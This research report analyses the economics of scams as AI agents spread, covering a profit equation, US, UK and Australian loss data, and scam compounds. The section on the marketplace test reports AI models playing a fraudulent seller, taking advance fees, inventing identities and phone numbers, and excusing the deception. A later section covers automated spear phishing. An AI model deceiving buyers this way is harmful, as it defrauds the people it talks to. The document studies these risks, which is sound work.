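# The economics of fraud when scammers and their targets both use AI agents

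## How a scam makes money

Fraud is the crime of using dishonesty to gain money or to make someone else lose it. The United Kingdom's Fraud Act 2006 names three ways of committing it: lying about something, hiding something the law obliges you to disclose, and abusing a position (Westmore and Owen, 2025, *Following the Fraud*). In everyday speech, "scam" mostly means the first of these, where somebody lies and somebody else pays because of the lie. *Authorised Payment Fraud* (Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam, 2026) treats "scam" and "fraud" as synonyms, as many laws and policies do, but acknowledges the complaint that this can trivialise the crime.

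In authorised payment fraud, criminals mislead or coerce the target into making or approving the payment. In unauthorised payment fraud, they steal passwords or break into systems and move the money without the target knowing. The authorised kind is harder for a bank to spot. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) lists the signals that normally reveal a thief, such as an unfamiliar device or odd timing, and these all look normal when the real customer is paying. UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body, counts the two kinds separately in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. In its latest figures, losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5% while authorised scams grew by 19%.

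Authorised fraud has always needed people to talk to the targets, who have had little to protect them except their own attention and any filter on their mailbox. AI agents change both. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that takes actions over several steps on someone's behalf, such as messaging, browsing or paying. A scammer can use one to write to strangers and keep them talking. A potential target can also have one, called a user's agent, that reads, shops, negotiates or pays for them. Whether scammers or targets come out ahead depends on where the money in a scam comes from and what it costs to get it.

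### From first message to cash-out

Romance-baiting is a good example because it includes every stage of a scam. The scammer befriends or courts a target for weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from the Southeast Asian compounds where criminal syndicates run these scams. Most of the 115 low-level scammers among them were trafficking survivors, whom the syndicates had forced to do the work.

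The scam starts with a "wrong number" text or a match on a dating site, from an account that the team has opened with a bought identity. Most people ignore it. A worker asks those who reply about their job, family, daily schedule and investment experience. The team drops anyone who has little money, replies slowly or stays doubtful. The worker moves the others to an encrypted messaging app, where the original platform can't monitor the conversation.

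The scammer then messages the target every day for weeks or months. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, a trade the team chose because most men wouldn't ask much about it. The scammer brings up investing gradually, as friendly mentoring.

Once the target trusts the persona, a senior operator takes over and directs them to a fake trading platform. (One trafficked worker had heard that a copy of such a platform cost a little over $200 on a Chinese shopping site.) The platform displays large gains, and the operator often lets the target withdraw a small amount of real money, which makes the platform look genuine. The target then deposits larger amounts. When they try to withdraw that money, the operators keep inventing fees or freeze the account until the target runs out of money or gives up.

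The scammer still has to turn the payment into money they can spend. In many scams it first goes to a mule account, a bank account or wallet that criminals use to move stolen money, often held in another person's name. Westmore and Owen studied £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank over eight weeks in 2024. Nearly 28% of the money paid into the accounts was gone within 15 minutes, another 25% went within the hour, and less than 15% was still there after a day. This is one bank's data, but it gives an idea of how little time there is to stop the money. *The Business of Exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025), a study of the finances of scam compounds, reports that launderers charge a percentage of the money they handle.

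*Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a 2026 RUSI commentary by Tom Robinson, reduces a scam operator's needs to three things: people to target, a means of communicating with and defrauding them, and a way to launder the proceeds. Online marketplaces sell all three as services, so each has something like a market price.

### The profit equation

Sellers who advertise by post have long done a simple sum: a mailing makes money if the chance of a sale, times the profit on a sale, exceeds the cost of sending one letter. A scam adds a conversation in the middle and a leak at the end. The profit from a campaign is

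**Profit = N × [r × (q × V × (1 − k) − c) − b]**

| Symbol | Meaning | In the romance scam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | number of targets contacted | people who get the opening text |
| b | cost of reaching one target | accounts, phone numbers, sending |
| r | reply rate: share of targets who answer | people who answer the "wrong number" |
| c | cost of one conversation | weeks of a worker's typing |
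| q | share of conversations that end in payment | people who deposit money |
| V | the payment | total deposits, less any early withdrawals |
| k | share lost in cashing out | launderers' cut, money that banks freeze |

An average conversation brings in q × V, of which the scammer keeps the fraction 1 − k. Subtracting the conversation's cost, c, gives the margin per conversation. Only a fraction r of contacts become conversations, so the average margin per contact is r times that amount. The scammer also pays b for every contact, whether or not anyone answers, and subtracting b gives the profit per contact. "Conversion rate" can mean either q, the rate per conversation, or r × q, the rate per contact.

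A scam makes money only if it meets two conditions. First, the margin on a conversation must be positive, which means q must exceed c ÷ (V × (1 − k)). If q is lower, more replies increase the loss. Second, r times that margin must exceed b.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. A scammer texts 100,000 people at 1 cent each. One in a hundred replies, a conversation costs $20 of labour, 2% of conversations end in a payment of $2,000, and cashing out eats 30%. That makes 1,000 conversations and 20 payments, or $40,000. The launderers take $12,000, the conversations cost $20,000 and the texts cost $1,000, leaving $7,000. Changing one or two terms at a time gives:

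| Case | Margin per conversation | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $8 | $7,000 |
| r halves, to 0.5% | $8 | $3,000 |
| q halves, to 1% | −$6 | −$7,000 |
| c falls to $2 | $26 | $25,000 |
| c falls to $2 and q halves | $12 | $11,000 |

The scam can stay profitable, though less so, when the reply rate halves, but not when q, the share of conversations that end in payment, does. Those payments have to cover the cost of all the other conversations. If each conversation costs the scammer $20 (c), about 1.5% must end in payment to break even. If c falls to $2, about 0.2% is enough.

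The equation leaves out overheads such as rent, recruiters, software and bribes, which appear in Amerhauser and Thill's map of what compounds spend money on. A campaign that is profitable according to the equation still has to cover its share of these. (Some of them belong in c because, like the cost of dormitories, they rise with the number of workers.) The equation also uses averages, although a scammer who drops doubtful targets early spends much less on them than on the ones who pay. Finally, it omits refunds. If a bank reimburses the victim, the bank bears the loss and the scammer keeps the money.

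### 350 million emails, 28 sales

Scammers don't publish accounts, so real values for these terms are rare. The classic measurement is of email spam, in *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). The researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely) that sent huge amounts of spam. They ran eight infected machines, which Storm used as relays between its controllers and the computers that sent the spam. They edited the spamming instructions that passed through so that the links led to their own copy of the online pharmacy that the spam advertised. The copy worked like the original up to the checkout, where it returned an error. They counted everyone who reached that point as a sale, without knowing whether the payment would have gone through.

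Over 26 days, the orders covered 347,590,389 pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million of them. People made 10,522 visits to the site and attempted 28 purchases, totaling $2,731.88.

The same arithmetic applies to a pharmacy that advertises by spam, though such a pharmacy isn't necessarily a scam in the sense above. If a visit counts as a reply, r was about 3 in 100,000, q was about 1 in 376, and V was close to $100. The cost c was roughly zero, since the website handled the sales. Kanich and colleagues assumed that the spammer would split the revenue evenly with the company behind the pharmacy, which is equivalent here to a k of one half. That leaves the spammer about $4 per million emails. Sending a million emails typically cost just under $80, so anyone paying that price would have lost most of that money.

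Yet the spam continued. The researchers suggested that Storm's operators were advertising for themselves and paid no one to send the mail, so b was little more than the wages of two or three good programmers divided by a very large N. The researchers had handled only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, and scaling up their results gave revenue of around $3.5 million a year before the split. They thought the profit margin might be thin enough for new defences to hurt the business.

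Because 28 sales is a small count, a rerun of the same campaign could plausibly have produced 20 or 40. Kanich and colleagues also warn strongly against reusing their rates in other settings.

The same study also followed two campaigns meant to get people to run a file disguised as postcard software, not to send money. These campaigns converted more than 40 times as many recipients per email, so r × q depends heavily on what the scammer asks for.

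### The cost to everyone else

Spam takes time and money to delete and filter, but spammers don't bear that burden, which economists call an externality. Drawing on the work of researchers who had infiltrated spammers' operations, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million.

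That is roughly $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue. The costs are for the United States only, while the revenue is worldwide. Using the same region for both would raise the ratio, as would using profit instead of revenue. The $20 billion cost estimate was also cautious, since other authors at the time often cited $50 billion.

In payment fraud, the victim's loss is the scammer's takings, so the harm starts at one dollar for each dollar taken, and the time and money everyone else spends on checking adds to it. The ratio of 100 therefore shouldn't be assumed to apply. But the scammer has the same incentive to send another million messages for a few dollars of expected profit, however much time and money other people spend dealing with them.

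### Which terms AI agents change

A scammer's agents affect b, c, r and q, with the most direct effect on c. Gressel and colleagues mapped a division of about 300 people in which 87% of the staff only made first contact and built trust, nearly all of it in scripted text. An agent that writes its own opening messages can also lower b a little, and writing them in the target's own language may raise r.

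The evidence on q is more indirect. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers chat on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, one human and one an AI agent, without telling them that either was a machine. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent got 46% to comply, and the human partners got 18%. But the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, the two apps were different, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The result makes it plausible that agents can match human scammers on q, but we can't estimate q from it.

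Even an automated scammer pays something for each conversation. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a test of AI models running a fake marketplace sale, states that the scheme needs very cheap text generation (a low c in the equation), conversations mostly with people who will pay (a high q), or a large enough payoff (a high V).

Agents have less direct influence on V and k. The target's savings and payment limits cap V, while k depends on banks and launderers. The insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study also said that syndicates reserve the final extraction of money for their most skilled people.

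A user's agent can raise or lower either r or q. It might discard a stranger's message before the user sees it, or answer one the user would have ignored. It might block a payment the user would have made, or make one the user would have hesitated over. The effect on a scammer depends on the delegation share, the fraction of targets whose contact with strangers goes through a user's agent. An agent that answers everyone and never pays raises r and lowers q. In the example above, each conversation with such an agent would cost a human-run operation $20 but an automated one only $2.

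## How much is lost, and how much of it involves AI

Estimates of what Americans lose to fraud range from $15.9 billion to $195.9 billion a year. In the profit equation, a loss total is N × r × q × V, the number of people who paid times the amount each paid, summed over every scam. It excludes the scammer's costs. If AI agents have already made scams cheaper or more persuasive, these totals should include more victims or larger payments, but many other changes would have the same effect.

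### What each total counts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, keeps a database of fraud reports from the public and from nearly 180 other sources, including police forces, companies and consumer groups. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's March testimony to Congress, gives 3 million reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025, up from 2.6 million reports and about $12.8 billion in 2024. Investment scams accounted for about half of the 2025 losses.

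The FBI collects complaints separately through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, up 26% in a year. Besides scams on consumers, this total includes ransomware, data breaches, and $3 billion that businesses lost to criminals who broke into or imitated email accounts to redirect payments. Fraud in the FBI's narrower sense accounts for 452,868 complaints and $17.7 billion. Adding the FTC's total to the FBI's would count some losses twice, because IC3 passes some of its complaints to the FTC.

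UK Finance, which takes its figures from banks and card companies, recorded £1.28 billion of fraud losses in 2025 across 4.06 million cases. A case is a card or account that lost money, so one person with two defrauded cards counts as two cases. In nearly four-fifths of the cases, a criminal used stolen card details to buy something online, by phone or by mail order. Authorised fraud accounts for only 248,070 cases but £576 million of the losses. The totals include money that banks later recovered.

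The loss figures exclude blocked attempts, which can grow much faster than losses. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, reports in a foreword to the same publication that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose by 62% in 2025. Authorised fraud cases rose by 7%.

Bank figures also miss many losses. UK Finance recorded £221.5 million in investment scam losses for 2025, while the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million every day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) gives £879.8 million, about four times as much. The gap is probably partly because people report to the police everything they think they lost, by any route, while UK Finance receives only the losses its members have confirmed as fraud on their own customers' accounts.

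Only rough estimates exist for worldwide losses. The best known is $442 billion, from a survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance. The business news site Zawya reports that INTERPOL gives the same figure for 2025 in its latest fraud assessment. Nasdaq Verafin, another vendor of fraud detection, puts consumers' worldwide losses for that year at £430 billion (well over $500 billion). Surveys reach people who never complain, but they magnify errors. If a survey interviews one adult in every 100,000, each respondent who claims to have lost $10,000 adds $1 billion to the estimate.

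### Scaling up for people who don't report

With its $195.9 billion figure, the FTC tries to account for victims who never report their losses. Its report on older consumers (FTC, 2025) explains that the calculation uses an earlier study, which searched the agency's complaints database for customers from nine of its court cases. In cases where the average loss was under $1,000, 2.0% of victims had complained, compared with 6.7% in cases where it was higher.

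The FTC then divided the losses reported for 2024 by these rates. Losses under $1,000 each totaled $154 million, and dividing by 0.02 gives $7.7 billion. Losses of $1,000 or more each totaled $12.6 billion, and dividing by 0.067 gives about $188 billion.

People who lost $10,000 or more filed 13% of the loss reports but account for 93% of the reported money. None of the nine cases had an average loss that high, so nearly the whole estimate depends on a reporting rate that the study didn't measure. If everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it, the total for 2024 would be $31.3 billion. The FTC calls this version very conservative, and it surely is, since some people who lose their savings are too ashamed to tell anyone. The higher estimate is six times as large, and the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how often people report these large losses.

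Other estimates fall in between. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies the FBI's total by 7.1 to get $148.2 billion for 2025, which in effect assumes that victims report about one in every seven dollars they lose.

Trends in reported losses are also unreliable, because the share of losses that people report can change. If people reported 8% of large losses instead of 6.7%, reported large losses would rise by 19% without any additional fraud.

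### More victims or larger payments

Dividing losses by reports gives a first idea of where growth comes from. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, and HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts the number of complaints in 2024 at 859,532. For Australia, the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* combines five national sources and finds losses of A$2.18 billion in 2025, from slightly fewer reports than in 2024.

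| Change from 2024 to 2025 | Reports or cases | Losses | Loss per report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FBI, all complaints | +17% | +26% | +7% |
| FBI, investment fraud | +52% | +32% | −14% |
| FBI, romance and similar scams | +29% | +38% | +7% |
| UK Finance, authorised fraud | +7% | +19% | +11% |
| Australia, all scams | −3% | +8% | +11% |

Many people who report a scam have spotted it and paid nothing, so the loss per report in the Australian row is the share of reporters who paid, times the average payment (V). Either could have risen. According to the ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, reports of online scams in which the person lost money rose by 31.8%, while the losses in them rose by 21%, so the average payment fell by about 8%. At least for online scams, the growth in losses came from more people paying. Reports of text-message scams dropped from 77,365 to 29,058, which probably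 also raised the share of reporters who paid, since presumably many of those reports came from people who had lost nothing.

The number of paying victims is N × r × q, so it can rise without a rise in q, the share of conversations that end in payment. Loss statistics can't separate these three factors. A scammer who contacts twice as many people generates as many complaints as one who becomes twice as persuasive. Only V can be observed, and only where the agency publishes the number of reports with a loss.

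UK Finance counts only cases where money was lost, and its average loss per case of authorised fraud rose from about £2,090 to £2,320. Among Americans aged 60 and over, FTC reports with a loss rose by 59% between 2020 and 2024 while the total lost quadrupled, so the average loss rose to about two and a half times its 2020 level. Most of the increase came from a small group of reports with very large losses. Reports of losses above $100,000 rose from 1,136 to 5,125, while those below $10,000 grew by only 39%. By 2024, losses above $100,000 made up 5% of older people's loss reports and 68% of the money lost.

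Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose by half last year, while the average loss per complaint fell from about $137,000 to $118,500. Scammers may be working through more targets and settling for less from each, as you would expect if conversations became cheaper, but the figures would look the same if more people with smaller losses had filed complaints.

The figures also lag behind the scams, because UK Finance logs a scam when the bank confirms it, and victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened. Some of the record losses of 2025 came from scams that began in 2023 or earlier.

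### Reports that mention AI

The most quoted figure for the United Kingdom is a 370% rise in reports that identify AI as an enabler of the fraud. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* takes it from the annual assessment by Report Fraud, the national reporting service. The City of London Police (2026), who run the service, put the rise at 395%, with victims identifying AI in 193 reports in the year to March 2025 and 956 the year after. Losses in those reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million.

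That is a steep rise from almost nothing, but £9.6 million is about 1% of the losses people reported to the police for investment fraud alone in 2025. The average AI report involved about £10,000, compared with £25,000 for the average investment fraud report. Report Fraud also replaced Action Fraud as the reporting service in December 2025, and a different form could easily change a count this small.

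The FBI introduced an "AI Related" label in its 2025 statistics, so there are no earlier counts for comparison. The label covers 22,364 complaints (2.2% of all complaints) and $893 million in losses (4.3% of all losses).

| FBI category, 2025 | Losses in AI-related complaints | Share of the category's losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | 1.0% |
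| Romance and similar scams | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints | $893 million | 4.3% |

The average AI-related complaint involves a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This is mostly because a larger share of AI-related complaints concern investment fraud, which causes large losses whether or not AI is used.

The FBI's label also covers some fraud committed without AI, because it applies whenever the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". A report from someone who paid a human scammer for a worthless "AI trading bot" would qualify. Such pitches are common enough that the FTC has brought cases against companies that made false claims about AI products for making money. An unknown part of the $893 million was therefore lost to scams that used AI only as a selling point.

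The FBI suggests that reported AI-related losses are too low. It notes that total investment fraud losses exceeded $8 billion, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. It may well be right about the victims, but the gap between total losses and those reported as involving AI isn't evidence for this, because most complaints would also fail to mention AI if scammers hardly used it.

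### Why victims can't tell

Suppose scammers use AI in a share s of frauds. Victims of those frauds notice and report it with probability d, and victims of the other frauds mention AI anyway with probability f. Then

**Share of reports that mention AI = s × d + (1 − s) × f**

About 6% of the FBI's investment fraud complaints mention AI. That could happen if scammers use AI in 6% of cases and every victim notices, if they use it in 60% of cases and one victim in ten notices, or if they never use it and 6% of victims mention it for some other reason. The reported share is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the true share. Growth in the reported share is also hard to interpret. After a year of news stories about deepfakes (AI-generated video or audio of real people), victims could become more likely to mention AI, whether or not it was used on them, while scammers' use of it stayed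 the same.

Victims mostly notice AI in video and sound. The City of London Police found that investment fraud made up the largest group of AI-related reports, and that these victims commonly described AI-generated videos of public figures endorsing an investment. One victim learned that the endorsement was probably fake only from warnings found after investing. Other victims believed that criminals had cloned a voice to get past telephone banking security, though they could hardly know this for certain.

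AI-written text is far harder to recognise. The workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed already typed scripted messages under invented identities, so a target who receives the same messages from a language model has few clues that a person didn't write them. When a scammer uses AI to translate, pick targets or build the fake trading platform, the victim never sees the AI being used.

Better evidence would have to come from the scammers' side. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can read the conversations of accounts they suspect, and they publish reports on scammers they have banned. These reports are good evidence that scammers use the models, and of how they use them. They can't show what share of fraud losses involves AI, because a company can't see scams run on other models and usually can't tell whether anyone paid. Scammers who run a downloaded model on their own machines leave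 no record with any AI company.

Official assessments have the same gap. The British government's National Assessment Centre judges that criminals are increasingly using generative AI, but doesn't quantify the increase. INTERPOL estimates that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, according to Zawya. Even if that is right, it doesn't mean AI caused the difference, since the richest and best organised groups may adopt new tools first.

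### AI, cryptocurrency and scam compounds

The timing suggests that something other than AI drove much of the growth. The FTC's figures imply that losses tripled from about $3 billion in 2020 to nearly $9 billion in 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022. Losses rose by about another 80% from 2022 to 2025. The FBI's totals follow a similar path, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022 and $20.9 billion in 2025. In Britain, losses to authorised fraud were about the same in 2025 (£576 million) as in 2021 (£583 million).

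Cryptocurrency may explain some of the rise in losses. Complaints that mention it account for $11.4 billion, more than half of the FBI's total. According to the FTC, older Americans' reported losses paid in cryptocurrency grew more than twentyfold between 2020 and 2024, and their losses by bank transfer grew more than eightfold. Scam compounds may also have contributed to the rise. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to compounds in Southeast Asia.

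The complaints make it hard to separate AI's contribution to losses from that of cryptocurrency and scam compounds. The FBI's tables give two figures for AI-related losses that also involved cryptocurrency, $659 million and $742 million, but both are roughly three quarters or more of the AI-related total. A single case can involve all three factors, as when a victim meets a fake trader on a dating app, sees a faked celebrity video and sends bitcoin to a compound in Myanmar.

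Comparing countries helps a little in judging AI's role. Scammers can use the same voice-cloning and text models against British and American targets, yet losses to people posing as the bank or the police fell to £55.5 million in the UK, the lowest since 2020, while losses to people posing as government officials nearly doubled in the US, to $798 million. The two categories aren't identical, but if AI were the main cause of impersonation scams, you'd expect losses to move in the same direction in both countries. UK Finance attributes the British fall to banks' investment in prevention and customer education. It also reports that checks such as matching the payee's name are much less effective against investment scams, where the victim knows whom they are paying and trusts them. Losses to investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams together rose by 35%.

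To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need data on the terms each cause changes. Faster payments and cryptocurrency should mainly lower k, the share lost in cashing out, and make larger payments possible, whether a person or a machine did the talking. More compounds should mean more workers and more conversations, but about the same number of conversations per worker. AI should raise the number of conversations per worker and lower the cost of each. Researchers could measure these effects directly, along with any change in q, using chat logs and staffing records from a raided compound that cover the months before and after it started using a language model. Messaging companies could add data on how many strangers an account contacted and how many replied.

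Another way to test AI's effect is to compare losses across countries with different languages. A scam compound that can't hire Finnish or Hungarian speakers gains more from a fluent model than one that targets English speakers, so AI's arrival should raise losses fastest in countries where scammers previously couldn't hire people who spoke the language. Banks would have to report losses by payment method and date of first contact, so that a slow investment scam counts in the year the conversation began.

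## What automation does to the scammer's costs

Until recently, nearly the whole cost of a scam conversation (c in the profit equation) was the time of the person typing, and criminals obtain much of that time by force. In 2023 the UN human rights office, OHCHR, said that gangs might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and another 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run scams (UN News, *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality across SE Asia*). OHCHR's *A Wicked Problem* (2026) estimates the whole workforce at 300,000 or more people, from 66 countries. Recruiters had lied to most of them about the job or the conditions.

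### What a forced worker costs

Captive workers cost little to keep. Compounds keep them in debt by charging inflated prices for amenities, and one of the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed was billed for "breathing seaside air".

OHCHR also cites an estimate that the scam industry in the Mekong region is worth over $43.8 billion a year. If all 300,000 people worked there, that would be about $146,000 per worker. The industry's worth and its headcount are both guesses about a hidden industry, but even a quarter of $146,000 would be far more than it costs to feed and guard someone. So a syndicate gains little by saving that cost. It gains more if an AI agent can hold conversations that the syndicate has no worker to handle, for instance in a language that nobody in the compound speaks.

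Many scam workers also use AI already. *How global scammers use U.S. tech to fleece people* (2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary series Frontline, follows Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. His software ran on AI models from American companies. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once, and records he smuggled out list some 50,000 targets in one month. That is roughly 1,700 a day, so most can't have received more than a few messages from him. If the syndicate spent $1,000 a month to keep him (an invented figure), it paid 2 cents per target.

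An agent working alone therefore has to compete with a captive worker who has AI tools. From late 2024 into 2025, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI. All of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish the tone of messages and draft replies. A minority described trials in which a model varied the opening messages or helped one worker answer several targets at once. Nobody described an agent that ran the whole trust-building stage. The main reason they gave was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying an AI company for access to its models.

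Some human work still pays well. Le (2026), in *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread*, describes a Telegram advertisement from late October for a "model" to work nights in Pakistan for $4,000 to $5,000 a month. The advertisement fits a pattern that Moses Ngeth, a security analyst who has reviewed thousands of them, associates with video calls in romance scams. Compounds already use face-swapping software for short calls, so a wage like that suggests the software doesn't yet satisfy every target. (It is only one advertisement, of course.)

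### Ten models play a dishonest seller

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Megan Squire of the security company F-Secure tested whether AI models would carry out a scammer's conversations, and how much this would cost. She chose a small and very common scam in which a seller on a site such as Facebook Marketplace lists an item for free, offers to deliver it for an advance fee, takes the money and never turns up. Squire gave the seller's role to ten models that run on commercial servers. She used plain instructions and did not try to defeat the models' safety training. The fee was $70, or $35 up front and $35 on delivery.

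Each model held 30 conversations with each of four buyers, for a total of 1,200. The same model also played the buyer. All four buyers wanted the patio furniture on offer and were willing to pay for delivery, but they needed different things before they would send money. The percentages below exclude conversations in which the seller refused to take part or stopped selling to warn the buyer.

| Buyer | What the buyer needs before paying | Paid in advance |
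| --- | --- | --- |
| Credulous | somewhere to send the money | 89% |
| Progressive | also a delivery date within a day or two, and terms that don't change | 87% |
| Cautious | something that lowers the risk, such as paying half now | 92% |
| Guarded | a sign that the seller is a real person they could find again | 21% |

Overall, 737 conversations (61%) ended with the buyer paying in advance, usually by the third turn. The models differed a great deal.

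| Model, 120 conversations each | Refused or warned | Buyer paid | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Cost per payment, both sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 | ≤ 0.1¢ |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 | ≤ 0.4¢ |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 | ≤ 3.8¢ |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 92 | 1 | ≤ 0.3¢ |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 5.4¢ |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0 | 89 | 12 | 0.4¢ |
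| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 2.6¢ |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 58 | 1 | 3.4¢ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 13.3¢ |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | no payments |

In the remaining conversations, the buyer walked away or the two sides reached no agreement. To check the automated labels, a human coder labeled 100 conversations without seeing them and chose the same outcome in 92.

Grok refused every time, mostly in its first message. Muse often dropped the role and told the buyer not to send money. In four further conversations it gave such a warning and then went back to selling, and three of those buyers paid. In 35 conversations, the buyer's defence against manipulation made it easier to defraud, because its reasoning treated a warning from Muse as a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in a message so that an AI agent will follow it as an instruction.

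Refusal counts are a poor measure of how safe the models are. Opus, Sonnet and GPT hardly ever refused, yet the buyer lost money in 25, 78 and 90 conversations respectively. Opus usually stayed in the seller's role and let the buyer pay on delivery, which turned the scam into an ordinary sale. Sonnet and GPT mostly took the money from the three easier buyers, but they gave in to the guarded buyer's objections in 59 of 60 conversations.

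In 472 conversations, the seller identified the exchange as a possible scam in its private reasoning or its messages. The buyer still paid in 133 of these, including 65 where Sonnet was the seller. The paper's title comes from one of those 65, in which Sonnet reasoned that the sale was legitimate because it intended to deliver the furniture, although it had none. Squire concludes that the models assessed their own honesty instead of the buyer's risk. When the seller played along, the buyer paid less often if the seller had recognised the possible scam (48% of conversations) than if its readable reasoning showed no sign of recognition (85%).

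Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM received 46 of the guarded buyer's 50 payments after making up an identity. Kimi invented a phone number in 16 of its conversations with this buyer and was paid in all 16. But the test confined both sides to the chat, so the buyer couldn't call the number, as an equally careful real person might have done.

Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment, and a scammer would pay only for the seller's side. The four cheapest models refused only once in 480 conversations. A scammer can choose one of these, so Grok's refusals don't raise costs as long as a cheap model complies. Even Opus costs only 13 cents per payment, which is less than 1% of a $35 fee.

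Squire instructed the buyers to want the item and to pay once they had what they needed, so nearly all of them were viable targets (people or agents who would pay if the scammer pursued them to the end). The 61% payment rate therefore does not estimate how often people would pay. The instructions also mentioned a simulation, which may have made the buyers more cooperative. Because the same model played both sides, a high payment rate could come from a skilful seller or a gullible buyer. Squire tested only one scam, at one price, in English. The cost figure is more reliable, because even if real buyers needed ten times as many messages, the four cheapest models would still cost only a few cents per conversation.

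### Tests with people

The seven-day trial by Gressel and colleagues is the closest thing to a test of a long scam on people. The AI agent got more volunteers to install an app than the human partners did. The volunteers also sent the agent 70 to 80% of all their messages and reported more emotional trust in it. It made some bad mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself twice, but volunteers accepted a casual apology. A few suspected a machine during the week, then convinced themselves otherwise. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it.

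The trial had 22 participants, so the gap in compliance (46% against 18%) amounts to about six people. Participants also had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Real targets can stop replying, and many do so in the first few messages, so we can't infer from the trial how many strangers an agent would keep talking for a week.

Still, it makes a rough cost estimate possible. Suppose an agent sends 40 replies a day for 30 days, or 1,200 in total. A typical paid conversation in Squire's test took three turns, so this one would be about 400 times as long. At her prices, the two sides together would cost about 40 cents at most with DeepSeek and about $16 with GPT. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because a model has to reread earlier messages before each reply. The agent in the romance trial limited this rereading by working from daily summaries and the last 20 messages.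 A worker who costs $1,000 a month and handles 100 targets at a time costs $10 per target a month. The insiders who said in 2025 that forced labour was cheaper may well have been right about the models they used then, but forced labour is much less likely to be cheaper than the cheapest models now.

The best-known trial of phishing, in which an email lures the recipient into clicking a link, is reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 101 people around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. In the group that received ordinary phishing, 12% clicked. An email written by human experts got 54% to click. An AI tool that looked up each recipient online and wrote a personal email also got 54%, and 56% when a person could correct its work.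 Each group had about 25 people, so one person's click changes the rate by about four percentage points.

The automated emails cost about 4 cents each for the AI and 1 cent for delivery. Doing the same research and writing by hand took Heiding and colleagues about 34 minutes per target. To estimate profit, they assumed that a successful email brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to money, a rate they borrowed from legitimate online marketing. At a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, the emails written by hand would lose $2 per hour of work, while the automated ones would earn about $95. Building the tool would cost around $16,000 in an engineer's time, which a scammer would recover after about 10,000 targets, or about 54,000 if only 0.6% of clicks lead to money.

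This comparison overstates the savings from automation, at least for the people in the trial. The profit calculation counts half an hour of expert time for every email, but the experts wrote a single email that suited everyone in their group. Dividing that half hour among 25 recipients brings the cost of each email to about 12 cents, including delivery. The automated email costs 14 cents because the calculation still allows a minute of human time for it. The researchers point out that one text is unlikely to suit a larger and more mixed audience. The tool would have a real advantage there, with the largest savings when the targets have little in common.

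Later work has been more cautious about sending such emails to people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares how suspicious readers find AI-written and real phishing emails but, for ethical reasons, does not measure how well the emails work on the people they target. Its ratings therefore can't update the earlier click rates.

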